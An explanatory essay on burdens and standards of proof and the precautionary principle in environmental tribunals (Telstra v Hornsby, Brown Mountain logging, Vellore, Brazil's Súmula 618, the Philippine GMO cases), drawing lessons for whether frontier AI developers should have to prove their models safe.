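# Making frontier AI developers prove safety: what environmental tribunals teach about the burden of proof

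## What burden of proof, standard of proof and precaution mean

The burden of proof is the duty to establish a disputed fact before a court, tribunal or regulator. It matters most when nobody can establish the fact either way, which happens often in environmental law. For example, a company may want to release a new chemical or dam a river, while objectors fear grave harm and the few studies conflict. The decision then depends on which side had to prove its case and how firmly. Environmental courts and licensing bodies have dealt with this problem for decades. Legislators now face it with artificial intelligence, where some proposals would require the companies that build the most powerful models to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

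### Burdens, standards and presumptions

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The *legal burden*, which American courts call the burden of persuasion, is the duty to convince the decision-maker. Whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The *evidential burden* is the lighter duty to produce enough evidence on a point that the decision-maker must consider it.

The difference between a duty to produce evidence and a duty to persuade has determined whether workers receive benefits. In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the Labor Department's "true doubt" rule, under which a sick miner or injured dockworker won benefits when the evidence was evenly balanced. The Department argued that "burden of proof" in the federal Administrative Procedure Act meant only a duty to produce evidence,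 which the claimants had done. The Court read the phrase as the duty to persuade, so claimants now lose when the evidence is evenly balanced.

The two duties can also fall on opposite sides. Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, give the example of self-defence in a murder trial. The accused must produce some evidence of self-defence, and the prosecution must then persuade the court that the accused did not act in self-defence. An environmental statute can divide the duties in the same way, by requiring objectors to produce some evidence of a threat and the company to then answer it.

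The burden that moves back and forth during a hearing is usually a third kind, which Prakken and Sartor call the tactical burden. It is the practical need to answer the other side's evidence or risk losing. Australian judges often call this an evidential burden too, as an article in *Hearsay*, the journal of the Queensland bar, explains. The legal burden does not move under either usage. When a judge writes that a burden has "shifted", it is worth checking which one the judge meant.

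The *standard of proof* is how convinced the decision-maker must be. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court described three standards. Ordinary civil cases require proof that a claim is more likely than not to be true, criminal cases require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, covers matters such as fraud and deportation. The Court treated the choice of standard as a way to allocate the risk of error. The two sides share that risk about equally under "more likely than not", and a higher standard puts more of it on the side that has to prove its case.

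An example shows how burden and standard combine. A factory applies to discharge a poorly studied chemical into a river. The objectors' expert points to a related compound that kills fish. The factory's expert cites two short tank tests in which the fish survived. After hearing both, the decision-maker thinks harm and safety are equally likely.

If the objectors must prove harm on the "more likely than not" standard, they fail, and the discharge goes ahead. If the factory must instead prove safety on the same standard, it fails, and the river stays as it is. Suppose the factory then pays for a year of further tests, and the decision-maker comes to think the discharge is about 70% likely to be safe, which would satisfy "more likely than not". Despite this much better evidence, the factory still loses if the statute requires clear and convincing proof of safety and the decision-maker takes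 that to mean something like 80%.

The first two outcomes have a close parallel in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a Maryland family's complaint over the schooling a district offered their disabled son. The administrative judge found the evidence close, put the legal burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court said the district bore the burden, the same judge found the evidence exactly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents, as the side asking for a remedy, and remarked that very few cases end in an exact tie.

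That remark holds when the standard of proof is 50%, but the burden matters more at higher standards. Let *p* be the decision-maker's confidence that the discharge is safe, and *s* the confidence the law requires. A factory that must prove safety wins only if *p* is greater than *s*. If the objectors must instead prove harm to the same standard, the factory wins unless 1 − *p* is greater than *s*. The two rules therefore give different results when *p* is between 1 − *s* and *s*. At a standard of 50%, they differ only when the evidence is tied. At 80%, they differ whenever *p* is between 20% and 80%, and the side that bears the burden loses.

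Courts seldom express the standard of proof as a number, and some judges reject doing so. *Hearsay* quotes the Australian judge Owen Dixon, who required "an actual persuasion" that a fact is true and thought a "mere mechanical comparison of probabilities" insufficient. On Dixon's view, the burden of proof matters even at the ordinary civil standard, because someone with almost no data on a chemical is not persuaded of anything. This is different from weighing two full cases and finding them equal, and it is the usual situation with a new technology.

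A *presumption* is a rule that treats one fact as established once somebody proves another. Andrew Ondecko, the miner in *Greenwich Collieries*, benefited from a presumption that black lung disease in anyone who had worked in the mines for at least ten years was caused by that work. For the river, a legislature might provide that any chemical that persists in water is presumed harmful to fish until the discharger produces evidence to the contrary. How much this helps the objectors depends on the legal system. In US federal civil cases, under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption requires the other side to produce evidence but does not shift the legal burden, unless a statute provides otherwise. So if the factory produced a credible study, the objectors would have to prove harm without the presumption.

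### Precaution, weak and strong

Under the *precautionary principle*, lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. Its best-known text is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), under which states are to apply a precautionary approach widely, "according to their capabilities". Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", they may not postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation because they lack "full scientific certainty".

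This rule is narrow. It stops governments from using one argument, that they should wait until the science is complete. It also has a *trigger*, meaning something that must be shown about the possible harm before precaution applies. Here, the trigger is that the damage would be serious or irreversible. The rule also takes cost into account. The words "burden of proof" do not appear in it, but people read them in anyway. A Penn State course page, *The Precautionary and Risk Based Principles*, quotes Principle 15 and then explains it as a duty on whoever takes the action to prove that it will do no harm.

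That duty comes from a non-binding statement that around 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote at the 1998 Wingspread conference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reprints it beside the Rio text. The statement applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if the harm would not be serious, and it places the burden of proof on the *proponent*, the person or company that wants to carry out the activity.

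Writers usually divide versions of the precautionary principle into a weak form, in which uncertainty does not excuse inaction, and a strong form, in which an activity may not begin until someone has shown it to be safe. Only the strong form assigns the burden of proof. Under the weak form, a regulator may restrict a factory's discharge on incomplete evidence, but the weak form alone does not determine whether the factory should get its permit when the evidence is evenly balanced.

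Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, reports the common charge that the precautionary principle is vacuous if read weakly and irrational if read strongly. *Precautions & nature* says the principle has twenty or more conflicting definitions, and warns that it can end up forbidding "regulation, inaction, and every step in between", since each carries some risk.

The charge of irrationality is strongest against a demand for absolute proof of safety, which no factory could ever meet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a misconception that reversing the burden of proof requires this. On its account, the proponent must prove safety to a set threshold, where previously opponents had to prove harm to a set threshold. This answers only part of the charge, because refusing permission can also do harm. For example, an unstudied chemical might replace one known to be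 poisonous. Whether a reversed burden leads to bad decisions of this kind depends on the threshold and on whether the decision-maker may consider the activity's benefits.

In *Addington*, Texas wanted to confine a man indefinitely in a mental hospital, and his lawyers argued that the state should have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. The Court refused, because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never meet that standard for anyone, including patients who badly needed treatment. It required clear and convincing evidence instead. The same reasoning applies to proof of safety in a young science, where too high a standard would amount to a ban.

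Another argument for the strong form, which the encyclopedia takes from the scholar Alessandra Arcuri, concerns incentives. If a factory may discharge a chemical until others prove harm, it has a reason not to study the chemical, since a study could only hurt its case. If it must first show safety, it has a reason to pay for the tests. Arcuri herself proposes a shared burden, in which opponents give some evidence of serious or irreversible harm and the proponent supplies information about the activity.

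### Four kinds of decision-maker

The same words about burden and standard have different effects before different bodies, mainly because the bodies answer different questions.

A *merits tribunal* decides afresh whether an activity should go ahead. The Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, Australia, which opened in 1980, does this for planning and pollution decisions. On merits review, the court "stands in the shoes" of the original decision-maker (Biscoe 2010, *Land and Environment Court of New South Wales*). The rules of evidence do not apply, and the commissioners who hear most such cases are mainly engineers, scientists, planners and other non-lawyers. Justice Duncan Kerr describes the aim of merits review as reaching the "correct or preferable decision".

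A burden of proof does not fit that setting well. In a 2010 compensation case, the Federal Court of Australia held that the parties before a federal merits tribunal bore no legal or evidential burden, only a "practical onus", meaning that a party whose case lacks support will probably fail. So a factory operator who cannot show that its discharge is harmless does not automatically lose. The tribunal can weigh the remaining doubt against the value of the project, or grant permission with conditions.

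A *reviewing court* decides only whether somebody else's decision was lawful. If a regulator has approved the discharge and the objectors go to court, they normally have to show a legal error, such as the regulator ignoring something the statute required it to consider. They could convince the judge that the science is evenly balanced and still lose, because a regulator may lawfully approve a project on balanced science unless the statute forbids it. Arguments about precaution in these cases are usually about how the regulator reasoned. The Land and Environment Court also hears cases of this kind, which only its judges may decide, so what the parties have to prove can differ entirely between two cases in the same court.

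An *international court* hears disputes between states. A state that complains about a neighbour's factory normally has to prove the facts it relies on. International courts also presume that states comply with their obligations, which puts the complaining state at a disadvantage. *Reversing the burden of proof to give effect to the precautionary principle* (2011) concedes that a reversal seems to conflict with this presumption and with the need for certainty in the rules of proof, but argues that these courts may have an inherent power to reverse the burden for the sound administration of justice. *The Precautionary Principle and a Fair Allocation of the Burden of Proof* (Ambrus, 2012) distinguishes settling such disputes from decisions that states make together before an activity starts. Shifting the burden seems natural while a permit is pending, but is harder to justify against a state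 accused of breaking the law.

A *licensing regulator* decides before the activity begins, and the activity is unlawful until the regulator approves it. An applicant who submits an incomplete file gets no licence, even if nobody objects. A general rule in American law has a similar effect. Under the provision at issue in *Greenwich Collieries*, the proponent of an order has the burden of proof in formal agency hearings unless a statute provides otherwise. A company applying for a licence is the proponent of an order, and so is an agency that wants to take an existing product off the market. The same provision can therefore put the burden on the company before launch and on the government afterwards. By requiring a licence, a legislature settles much of the question of who bears the burden, even if the statute doesn't mention it.

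### Why the question arises for frontier AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. People fear harms such as help with biological weapons and the loss of human control over the models, but researchers disagree about how likely these harms are and how to test for them. This resembles the factory and its chemical, but the developer also holds most of the evidence: the model, its training records and the results of internal tests. Courts have long taken this kind of imbalance into account. *Hearsay* cites a maxim from 1774, still used in Australia, that judges should weigh evidence according to what each side had the power to produce. The family in *Schaffer* similarly argued that nobody should have to prove facts "peculiarly within the knowledge" of an opponent. The Supreme Court called this their most plausible argument but rejected it, because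 the statute already gave parents access to the school's records and a right to an independent expert evaluation, at public expense if they disagreed with the school's own. People outside an AI company have few such rights. A legislature could give them some, or it could make the developer prove safety.

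## What must be shown before the burden moves: the Australian test

A legislature can require objectors to prove harm until someone has shown a certain amount about the danger, and then require the developer to prove safety. Australian courts have developed such a rule, which later judges usually trace to *Telstra v Hornsby Shire Council* (2006), a dispute over mobile phone antennas on the roof of a suburban club.

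### The Telstra case

To improve poor mobile coverage in Cheltenham, in north-west Sydney, the phone company Telstra arranged to put two panel antennas on the roof of the Cheltenham Recreation Club. Residents feared that the electromagnetic energy would damage their health. Hornsby Shire Council refused permission, although its own officers had recommended approval, and Telstra appealed to the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales. *Getting connected with the precautionary principle* (Bateman and Cashmere, 2006) describes the appeal as a merits review.

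Some residents argued that the technology was too new for its effects to have emerged, and that inconclusive research was a reason for caution. They wanted the court to apply the precautionary principle whether or not the antennas met the national exposure standard. According to an engineer's blog post about the case, *precautionary principle and australian* (2010), neither the council nor the residents called an expert. Telstra called two, and the court appointed a third.

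Brian Preston, the court's chief judge, used the case to work out when the precautionary principle applies. There must be both a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and considerable scientific uncertainty about that threat. *The Judicial Development of the Precautionary Principle* (Preston, 2017) restates this test and defends it against critics.

The first condition can be met before any damage has happened. The decision-maker considers how large an area the damage could affect, how severe and long-lasting it might be, how far it could spread through connected systems, and how much people value what is at risk. The decision-maker also considers whether the damage could be managed or reversed, and at what cost. Public concern counts too, depending on how rational it is and what evidence supports it.

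For the second condition, the decision-maker considers how good the evidence of possible harm is, what kind of uncertainty remains, and whether research could reduce it at reasonable cost and within a reasonable time. The statutory phrase "lack of full scientific certainty" cannot be read literally, because science is never fully certain and every project would qualify. Preston ties the required uncertainty to the gravity of the harm, so a highly uncertain threat is enough if the statute refers to serious or irreversible damage, but the threat must be better established if the statute covers milder harms.

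The threat must still have "reasonable scientific plausibility", a test that the court took from the legal scholar Nicolas de Sadeleer. Speculation isn't enough, but a rigorous hypothesis can pass even if only a minority of scientists support it. The precautionary principle also doesn't apply when the science already shows that damage will follow, in which case the decision-maker should take ordinary preventive measures.

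Once both conditions hold, the decision-maker must assume that the threat is real unless the proponent shows that it is absent or negligible. A proponent who fails to show this does not automatically lose the application, because the burden shifts only on the question of environmental damage. The decision-maker still weighs the assumed damage against social and economic considerations, and the principle does not require the damage to outweigh them.

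The court called this a shift of the "evidentiary burden", but the proponent must do more than produce some evidence. If the proponent produces a credible study and the decision-maker is still evenly divided about the threat, the decision-maker must still treat the damage as real. On this one question, therefore, the proponent effectively carries the legal burden.

In the factory example, evidence that a related compound kills fish is probably enough for scientific plausibility, and the two short tank tests leave considerable uncertainty. The factory must then show that the risk to the river is negligible. If it cannot, the decision-maker assumes that fish will die and asks whether the project is worth that loss, or whether a filter would prevent it.

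Telstra never had to discharge this burden, because the first condition was not met. The court accepted expert evidence that the antennas' emissions "would not conceivably cause any adverse biological health effect". Preston lists the case among several in which telecommunications equipment met the safety standards by a significant margin. In *The Precautionary Principle in the Context of Mobile Phone and Base Station*, Dolan and Rowley (2009), who worked for mobile industry associations, put public exposure from base stations in general at between 0.002% and 2% of the international guidelines, or 50 to 50,000 times below them. For sources that were already common, the blog post gives 0.005% for FM radio, 0.00135% for AM radio and 0.0003% for television, apparently as shares of the permitted limit.

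The judge also found that Telstra's proposal already contained a good deal of precaution. The national standard included safety margins, an industry code required compliance with it, and Telstra had estimated the emissions in advance and chosen equipment to keep them low. The residents' fears had no reasonable basis in evidence, and the judge wrote that democratic institutions should dispel such fears rather than act on them. The court granted consent with conditions, according to InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law.

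Because the first condition was not met, the passages about the burden did not affect the result. Later courts adopted them anyway, often in cases with much better evidence of a threat.

### Brown Mountain: a case that met the test

In *Environment East Gippsland Inc v VicForests* (2010), a conservation group sued in the Supreme Court of Victoria to stop VicForests, a state-owned timber company, from logging four blocks of old-growth forest at Brown Mountain, about 91 hectares in all. Victoria's timber code required VicForests to comply with the precautionary principle, so the group could ask the court to enforce that principle.

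Unlike the residents of Cheltenham, the group had field evidence. In early 2009 it had sent the state environment department the results of night-time surveys of tree-dwelling mammals and large owls in one of the blocks. Justice Osborn found that the blocks contained the long-footed potoroo, an endangered marsupial, and exceptionally high densities of two species of glider. Specific wildlife rules already required protected zones in those circumstances, so the group did not need the precautionary principle to protect the potoroo and the gliders.

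The principle mattered for species that people knew less about. The judge issued conditional injunctions that barred logging until field surveys were done for two endangered frogs and for the spot-tailed quoll, a carnivorous marsupial. The authorities also had to finish reviewing the areas set aside for two species of owl. If the surveys found a quoll, the authorities would have to review the quoll's reserves as well. The judge ordered the search for quolls without first requiring proof that any lived there.

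Osborn set a low bar for the first condition. As Preston describes it, a threat can be extremely unlikely and still count, provided it is not far-fetched or fanciful. For the second condition, Osborn required "substantial" uncertainty. Schuijers (2023) points out in *Responding to Ecological Uncertainty in the Context of Climate Change* that Osborn did not define this term. Victoria later amended its timber code to adopt Osborn's understanding of the principle.

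The order was milder than the language of *Telstra* might suggest. VicForests had to wait to log until someone had looked for frogs and quolls, but it did not have to prove that logging would be harmless to them.

### Where the shift came from

The giant burrowing frog, one of the Brown Mountain frogs, also featured in *Leatch v National Parks and Wildlife Service* (1993), the case that introduced the precautionary principle to the Land and Environment Court. A local council needed a licence to "take and kill" endangered animals so that it could build a road, and an objector named Leatch challenged the licence. The wildlife statute did not mention the precautionary principle, but Judge Paul Stein called the principle "a statement of commonsense" and refused the licence because so little was known about the animals' numbers, habitat and behaviour. He added that better information might justify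 a licence in future. Stein decided the case without the two-condition test, which came thirteen years later.

In 1999, a South Australian court explicitly placed the burden of proof on the proponent of a development. A state commission had approved tuna farms in coastal waters, and the Conservation Council of South Australia appealed. Cole (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle*, reports that Judge Trenorden required the proponent to show, on the balance of probabilities, that the farms complied with the principles of ecologically sustainable development. The proponent therefore had to show that the likely consequences, weighted by risk, did not suggest serious or irreversible damage. The court refused consent because the farms would have been sustainable only with a system of monitoring and adjustment that nobody could put in place. A higher court upheld the refusal.

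The burden Trenorden imposed was heavier than the one in *Telstra*. A tuna farmer had to show that the whole project met a planning requirement, while a proponent who fails to meet the *Telstra* burden faces an adverse assumption on one question and can still win on the others. Some Indian and Brazilian courts go further and place the burden on the developer from the start.

Cole argues that objectors must logically go first even under Trenorden's approach, and cites a suggestion that they should have to prove on the balance of probabilities that a threat exists. This test is easier to meet than it sounds, because a threat is only a possibility of harm. In the factory example, the objectors would have to persuade the decision-maker that there is a real risk to the fish, but not that the fish will probably die.

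The law is less settled on how real the risk must be. Preston reports that the South Australian court took "threat" to mean "likelihood" or "probability", although a textbook he quotes summarises the court's requirement as "a likelihood or possibility". The Victorian test requires only that the risk not be fanciful. If experts put the chance of a disaster at one in a hundred, the choice between these readings could determine who bears the burden of proof.

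### Can objectors without data meet the first condition?

In *Telstra*, the objectors could not show a scientifically plausible threat. The legal scholar Jacqueline Peel criticised the decision in 2007, and Preston sets out her arguments before answering them. Peel objected that requiring scientific plausibility leaves the public to bear any harm that lacks scientific support so far, however little the activity is worth to society. She argued that a community that wants precaution against such a harm may have an equal claim to be rational.

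Preston replies that the statute refers to "scientific" certainty, so the threat must be scientifically plausible. This argument is fairly weak, because "scientific" in the statute describes the certainty that is missing, and the threats need only be of "serious or irreversible" damage. His practical argument is better. If implausible threats counted, a ban would probably be the only precaution that could address them, and anyone could obtain one by alleging a catastrophe. Precautions can also cause harm.

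*Telstra* is a poor test of whether the bar is too high, because the residents offered no scientific evidence and did not contest the experts. Objectors who find one credible scientist with a rigorous hypothesis might do much better, even if most of the field disagrees.

The harder problem is that objectors may be unable to get the evidence. At Brown Mountain, conservationists could walk into a public forest at night and count animals, but people outside a frontier AI company cannot inspect an unreleased model in the same way. If the proponent controls the only means of studying a threat, objectors may fail at the first condition only because nobody has done the research. Alessandra Arcuri argues that a duty to prove safety encourages testing, but this applies only weakly to a rule with a trigger, since the duty arises only after someone else has found evidence of a threat.

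A regulator's duty to decide whether threats are serious or irreversible can help objectors a little. It lets them insist on an answer, although it gives them no new evidence. Schuijers describes a 2022 Federal Court case about a mining company's planned works in a Tasmanian rainforest. A government official had identified threats to the Tasmanian masked owl but had not decided whether they were serious or irreversible. The court held that this was an error because the official had to consider the question actively and make a finding.

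### Does assuming the threat is real overstate weak evidence?

Peel also called the assumption "overly stark". In the factory example, suppose a fish kill would do 100 units of damage, the project would bring 30 units of benefit, and the decision-maker puts the chance of a fish kill at 10%. The expected damage is 10, so the project looks worthwhile. If the decision-maker must assume that the fish will die, the damage is 100 and the project does not look worthwhile. If the same 10% risk had narrowly failed the first condition, the principle would not have applied at all, so small differences in the evidence can have a very large effect. Peel proposed instead comparing the risk-weighted consequences of the available options, which many Australian versions of the principle expressly call for.

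Preston answers that the proponent only has to show that the risk is negligible, that other considerations can outweigh the assumed damage, and that the response must be proportionate. He argues that without the assumption, the principle might not affect the decision. His point about proportionality is the most persuasive, because under *Telstra* decision-makers must consider the probability of harm when they choose precautions. In the factory example, this would favour a cheap filter over a refusal. But the decision-maker then has to assume the damage is certain at one stage and ask how likely it is at the next, and the judgment does not fully explain how to do both.

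Schuijers objects instead that the burden may be impossible to discharge. The principle applies only if there is considerable uncertainty about the threat, and while that uncertainty remains, the proponent cannot realistically prove that the threat is negligible. This is a serious problem when a court hears all the evidence together, because a judge who still finds considerable uncertainty after hearing both sides has almost decided that the proponent failed. Shifting the burden makes more difference if the proponent then has time to gather new evidence, as with the surveys at Brown Mountain.

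Schuijers would therefore stop describing the precautionary principle as a shift in the burden of proof. On her account, it lowers the standard of proof for the party who alleges harm. That party must show a serious or irreversible threat and some uncertainty about it, and the decision-maker must then take a precautionary approach. A proponent with no evidence against the threat should generally act as though it were certain. A proponent with some evidence, or a credible plan to get it before significant harm occurs, may have more freedom. She adds that courts reviewing decisions have not in practice required proponents to prove there is no risk.

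This fits the orders courts have made better than the language of *Telstra* does. In a 2022 case about the tree geebung, an endangered Victorian tree, the court found very substantial uncertainty about the effects of logging. It then worked out the minimum practicable protection: surveys to find mature trees, a buffer with a radius of at least 50 metres and a 10-metre firebreak. VicForests could depart from these rules where following them was not reasonably practicable, but it had to record and report every tree it damaged.

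Objectors may still have to meet the ordinary civil standard, but they have to prove a risk of harm rather than the harm itself, so "a lower standard of proof" is not quite accurate. Under *Telstra*, the decision-maker may conclude that other considerations outweigh the assumed damage. Schuijers's version is stricter in this respect. She argues that once the conditions hold, economic benefits can influence which precautions a decision-maker chooses but cannot justify taking none.

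### How appeal courts have treated the test

Appeal courts have generally upheld the test in logging cases. In 2020 Justice Mortimer of the Federal Court found that VicForests had not applied the precautionary principle in 66 forest blocks inhabited by the greater glider and Leadbeater's possum. Mortimer treated the threat as the main question, and reasoned that once it was serious, VicForests could not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for half-hearted measures. VicForests won its appeal in 2021 because of an exemption for forestry in the federal statute, but Schuijers reports that it lost every argument about the precautionary principle. The appeal judges rejected its claim that the principle was too vague to enforce, and compared the principle to the familiar legal standard of "reasonable care".

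VicForests lost again in *Environment East Gippsland Inc v VicForests (No 4)* (2022), a Supreme Court of Victoria case about whether logging threatened two species of glider in a way that engaged the precautionary principle. The trial judge found that VicForests' operations did not comply with the regulations, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the company's appeal in *VicForests v Environment East Gippsland Inc & Anor* (2023).

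The most serious challenge to the test came later in 2023, in an appeal about a ring road at Bunbury, Western Australia. The project covered about 300 hectares, a third of it native vegetation. The official who approved it had applied the precautionary principle to only one of the protected species, and objectors argued that this was not enough. All three judges of the Full Federal Court dismissed the appeal, but *A cautious approach to the precautionary principle* (2023), an analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks, explains that they disagreed about what the principle requires.

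Justices Jackson and Kennett focused on the word "postponing" in the statute's version of the principle. In their view, approving or refusing a project does not postpone a measure to prevent environmental degradation, so the principle does not directly apply to the decision. They thought officials must be aware of the principle and reason consistently with it, but need not check the two conditions for each species. Justice Feutrill took the conventional view that refusing a project can be a measure to prevent degradation. On that view, if both conditions hold, the official must treat the uncertain damage as certain and take it into account.

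Under the majority's reading, the *Telstra* shift has little effect on federal project approvals. That reading is hard to reconcile with the masked owl decision of the previous year. It depends on the wording of the federal statute, which requires ministers only to take account of the precautionary principle. The Victorian timber code required VicForests to apply the principle, and courts were willing to stop logging when VicForests failed to do so.

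## Courts that place the burden on the developer from the start

Courts in India, Brazil and the Philippines have gone further than *Telstra*. They start from the position that the developer should prove safety, although most still look for some sign of danger first.

### India

In *Vellore Citizens Welfare Forum vs. Union of India* (1996), a citizens' group sued in the Supreme Court of India over tanneries in Tamil Nadu that were discharging untreated waste into fields, roadsides and the River Palar. The Asian Development Bank's case summary, *Vellore Citizen Welfare Forum vs. Union of India, AIR 1996 SC 2715*, puts the damaged farmland at nearly 35,000 hectares. The Court accepted that leather earned foreign exchange and provided jobs, but held that the industry had no right to destroy the environment. Justice Kuldip Singh declared the precautionary principle part of Indian law. He added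 that the "onus of proof" is on the developer or industrialist to show that the activity is "environmentally benign".

This burden can hardly have affected the result, since the tanneries had already polluted the river. Singh explained it only briefly. The Supreme Court of India gave fuller reasons three years later in *A.P. Pollution Control Board v. Prof. M.V. Nayudu* (1999), where the harm had not yet happened.

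Surana Oils wanted to make castor oil derivatives near two lakes that supply water to Hyderabad and Secunderabad. The by-products would include spent nickel catalyst, which the state pollution control board considered hazardous. A state order restricted development within ten kilometres of the lakes, but the state government exempted the company. The board refused consent anyway, and the company appealed to a retired judge who sat without a technical adviser. The company's evidence included affidavits from a retired scientist and from the chairman of its own board. The judge concluded that the factory was "not a polluting industry", and the High Court declined to interfere in such a technical matter.

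Justice Jagannadha Rao of the Supreme Court reasoned that courts often have to decide before the evidence is in, because toxicologists rely on animal tests or short studies on cells, and a cancer may appear long after the exposure that caused it. He concluded that whoever wants to change the status quo must prove the absence of harm. Otherwise the people opposing the change would carry the burden, "a procedure which is not fair". The developer must show that there is no "reasonable ecological or medical concern", by the standard of a reasonable person. If the developer's evidence is insufficient, the court presumes in favour of the environment, so the developer carries the legal burden.

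Rao took much of this from an article about precaution in Australia, and he called the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales the ideal body for such disputes. Seven years later, that court set out its two conditions in *Telstra*. Rao's threshold was looser. He referred to an "identifiable risk" of serious or irreversible harm and to risks that are "uncertain but non-negligible", but objectors in India still have to point to a risk of this kind.

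The Supreme Court of India heard the case again in *A.P. Pollution Control Board II vs. Prof. M.V. Nayudu* (2000). By then, several environmental authorities had advised that the industry was hazardous and had a high potential to pollute, according to ADB's *AP Pollution Control Board II vs. Prof. MV Nayudu, 2001 (India)*. The Court disallowed the exemption and doubted that any government department could keep track of the plant's pollution. Given this evidence of danger, the company would probably have lost under an ordinary burden of proof too.

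The Supreme Court of India had meanwhile limited the rule in *Narmada Bachao Andolan vs. Union of India* (2000), a challenge to the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada river. The majority held that the burden falls on whoever wants to change the status quo if the extent of the likely damage is unknown, and that this rule will ordinarily apply to polluting projects. Where the effects are known, the question is how to mitigate them. The majority considered the effects of a large dam known and let construction continue. Justice Bharucha dissented because the government had cleared the dam without proper environmental data. The Court repeated the majority's limit in a later judgment.

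Mongabay-India's *Precautionary principle and its tryst with the Indian judiciary* (2020) calls the Court's treatment of precaution in *Narmada* "bizarre and problematic". The limit is defensible, since *Telstra* also leaves known damage to ordinary prevention. But a court must first decide whether the effects are known, and a developer can escape the burden by persuading it that they are. The dissent shows how far judges can differ on this with the same record. Indian courts have also applied the limit inconsistently. Mongabay-India notes that the Court relied on the precautionary principle to protect the Taj Mahal from coal smoke, even though it described the damage as "established beyond doubt".

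Many of these disputes now go to the National Green Tribunal, which Parliament created in 2010. Its judges sit with scientific experts, much as Rao had recommended, and the ordinary rules of evidence do not bind them. The tribunal's statute requires it to apply the precautionary principle but does not mention the burden of proof, so the tribunal follows *Vellore* and *Nayudu* in placing the burden on the developer, subject to the limit from *Narmada*. A company must therefore answer reasonable concerns about a discharge whose effects are unknown, but if its project's effects are well understood, it will mostly argue about mitigation.

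### Brazil

Brazil's Superior Tribunal de Justiça, its highest court for non-constitutional federal law, sums up settled case law in one-sentence statements called *súmulas*. The court's *Súmula n. 618* (2018) states that the reversal of the burden of proof applies to lawsuits over environmental degradation. The court lists twelve earlier rulings in support, the oldest from 2009.

These actions are civil suits, not permit disputes like those in Australia and India. Public prosecutors often bring them, usually over harm that has already happened or may still be going on. In one of the twelve precedents, decided in 2010, prosecutors in Rio Grande do Sul sued the oil company Petrobras and a refinery over mercury contamination, seeking compensation, repairs and preventive measures.

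The rule builds on strict liability. In an ordinary damage claim, the claimant must prove that the defendant was at fault, that damage occurred and that the defendant caused it. A Brazilian statute of 1981 removed the need to prove fault in environmental cases. In the mercury case, the trial judge went further and reversed the burden on other elements of liability. The Superior Tribunal de Justiça unanimously upheld this, quoting an earlier ruling that the defendant must then prove either that it did not cause the damage or that the substance it released is not potentially harmful.

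In the Superior Tribunal de Justiça's *Agravo regimental no agravo em recurso especial* (2015), people sued a power company because fish production fell after the company built a hydroelectric dam. Only the cause of the loss was in dispute, so the company had to show that its dam was not responsible. The court has since applied the súmula to the clearing of Amazon forest in *Recurso Especial nº 2200069*, where it also presumed that the clearing had caused intangible harm to the public unless the defendant proved otherwise.

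Koerich (2019) finds that the precedents for the súmula do not settle whether reversal is compulsory, although its wording suggests that it is. In the mercury case, Justice Herman Benjamin relied on signs of serious contamination and on the trial judge's reasons. He also quoted Álvaro Mirra, a São Paulo judge, who would keep an evidential burden on the claimant, requiring concrete, scientifically based evidence that degradation is probable before the defendant has to answer. Souza (2019), in *Súmula 618 do Superior Tribunal de Justiça*, raises the same problem and also asks when in the case a judge should reverse the burden. A company that learns of the reversal only in the final judgment has lost its chance to commission the tests it needed.

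### The Philippines

The Philippine Supreme Court wrote the precautionary principle into its procedural rules for environmental cases in 2010. Under Rule 20, a court applies the principle when there is no full scientific certainty that a human activity causes an environmental effect, and it gives the constitutional right to a healthy environment the benefit of the doubt. The Court's notes on the rule describe this as a last resort, for cases where the ordinary rules of evidence would treat the environmental claimant unfairly. Unlike *Telstra*, Rule 20 does not require a scientifically plausible threat, although judges may consider how serious the possible harm is.

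The Court used the rule in *ISAAA v Greenpeace* (2015), about field trials of Bt aubergine, which was engineered to produce a soil bacterium's protein that protects it from a common insect pest. The judges found that experts disagreed about the crop's safety and that any harm might be serious and irreversible. They permanently stopped the trials and struck down the government's system for assessing genetically modified crops. Genetic Literacy Project's *Philippine's ban on GMO eggplant a defeat for science* (2015) criticised the decision to strike down the system because it could throw approvals into chaos.

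The ruling lasted less than eight months. In July 2016, *SC reverses ruling on Bt ‘talong’ tests* (Torres and Domingo, 2016) reported that the Court had granted nine motions for reconsideration and set its decision aside as moot. According to the Inquirer, the trials had ended and their permits had expired, so the Court had no live dispute to decide. The Court did not hold that it had been wrong about precaution, and Rule 20 stayed in force.

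The same arguments came up again over Golden Rice, which contains added beta-carotene to reduce vitamin A deficiency. In April 2023, the Supreme Court issued a writ of kalikasan, a remedy that protects the right to a healthy environment, against the rice and Bt aubergine (MindaNews, *Supreme Court issues writ of kalikasan against Golden Rice, Bt eggplant*, 2023). A year later, the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for both crops and barred commercial growing until the government agencies "submit proof of safety and compliance with all legal requirements" (quoted by Rappler). Regulators had already assessed and approved the crops, so in effect the court required the agencies to prove their case again to a less specialised audience.

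In August 2024, the Court of Appeals narrowed its order to the two crops because a wider one might have violated the right to due process. It kept the rest of the order, citing the lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' impact, according to the Inquirer. PhilRice, the government institute that developed the local Golden Rice, asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision. In December 2025, Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported that the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case and that the ban remained in effect.

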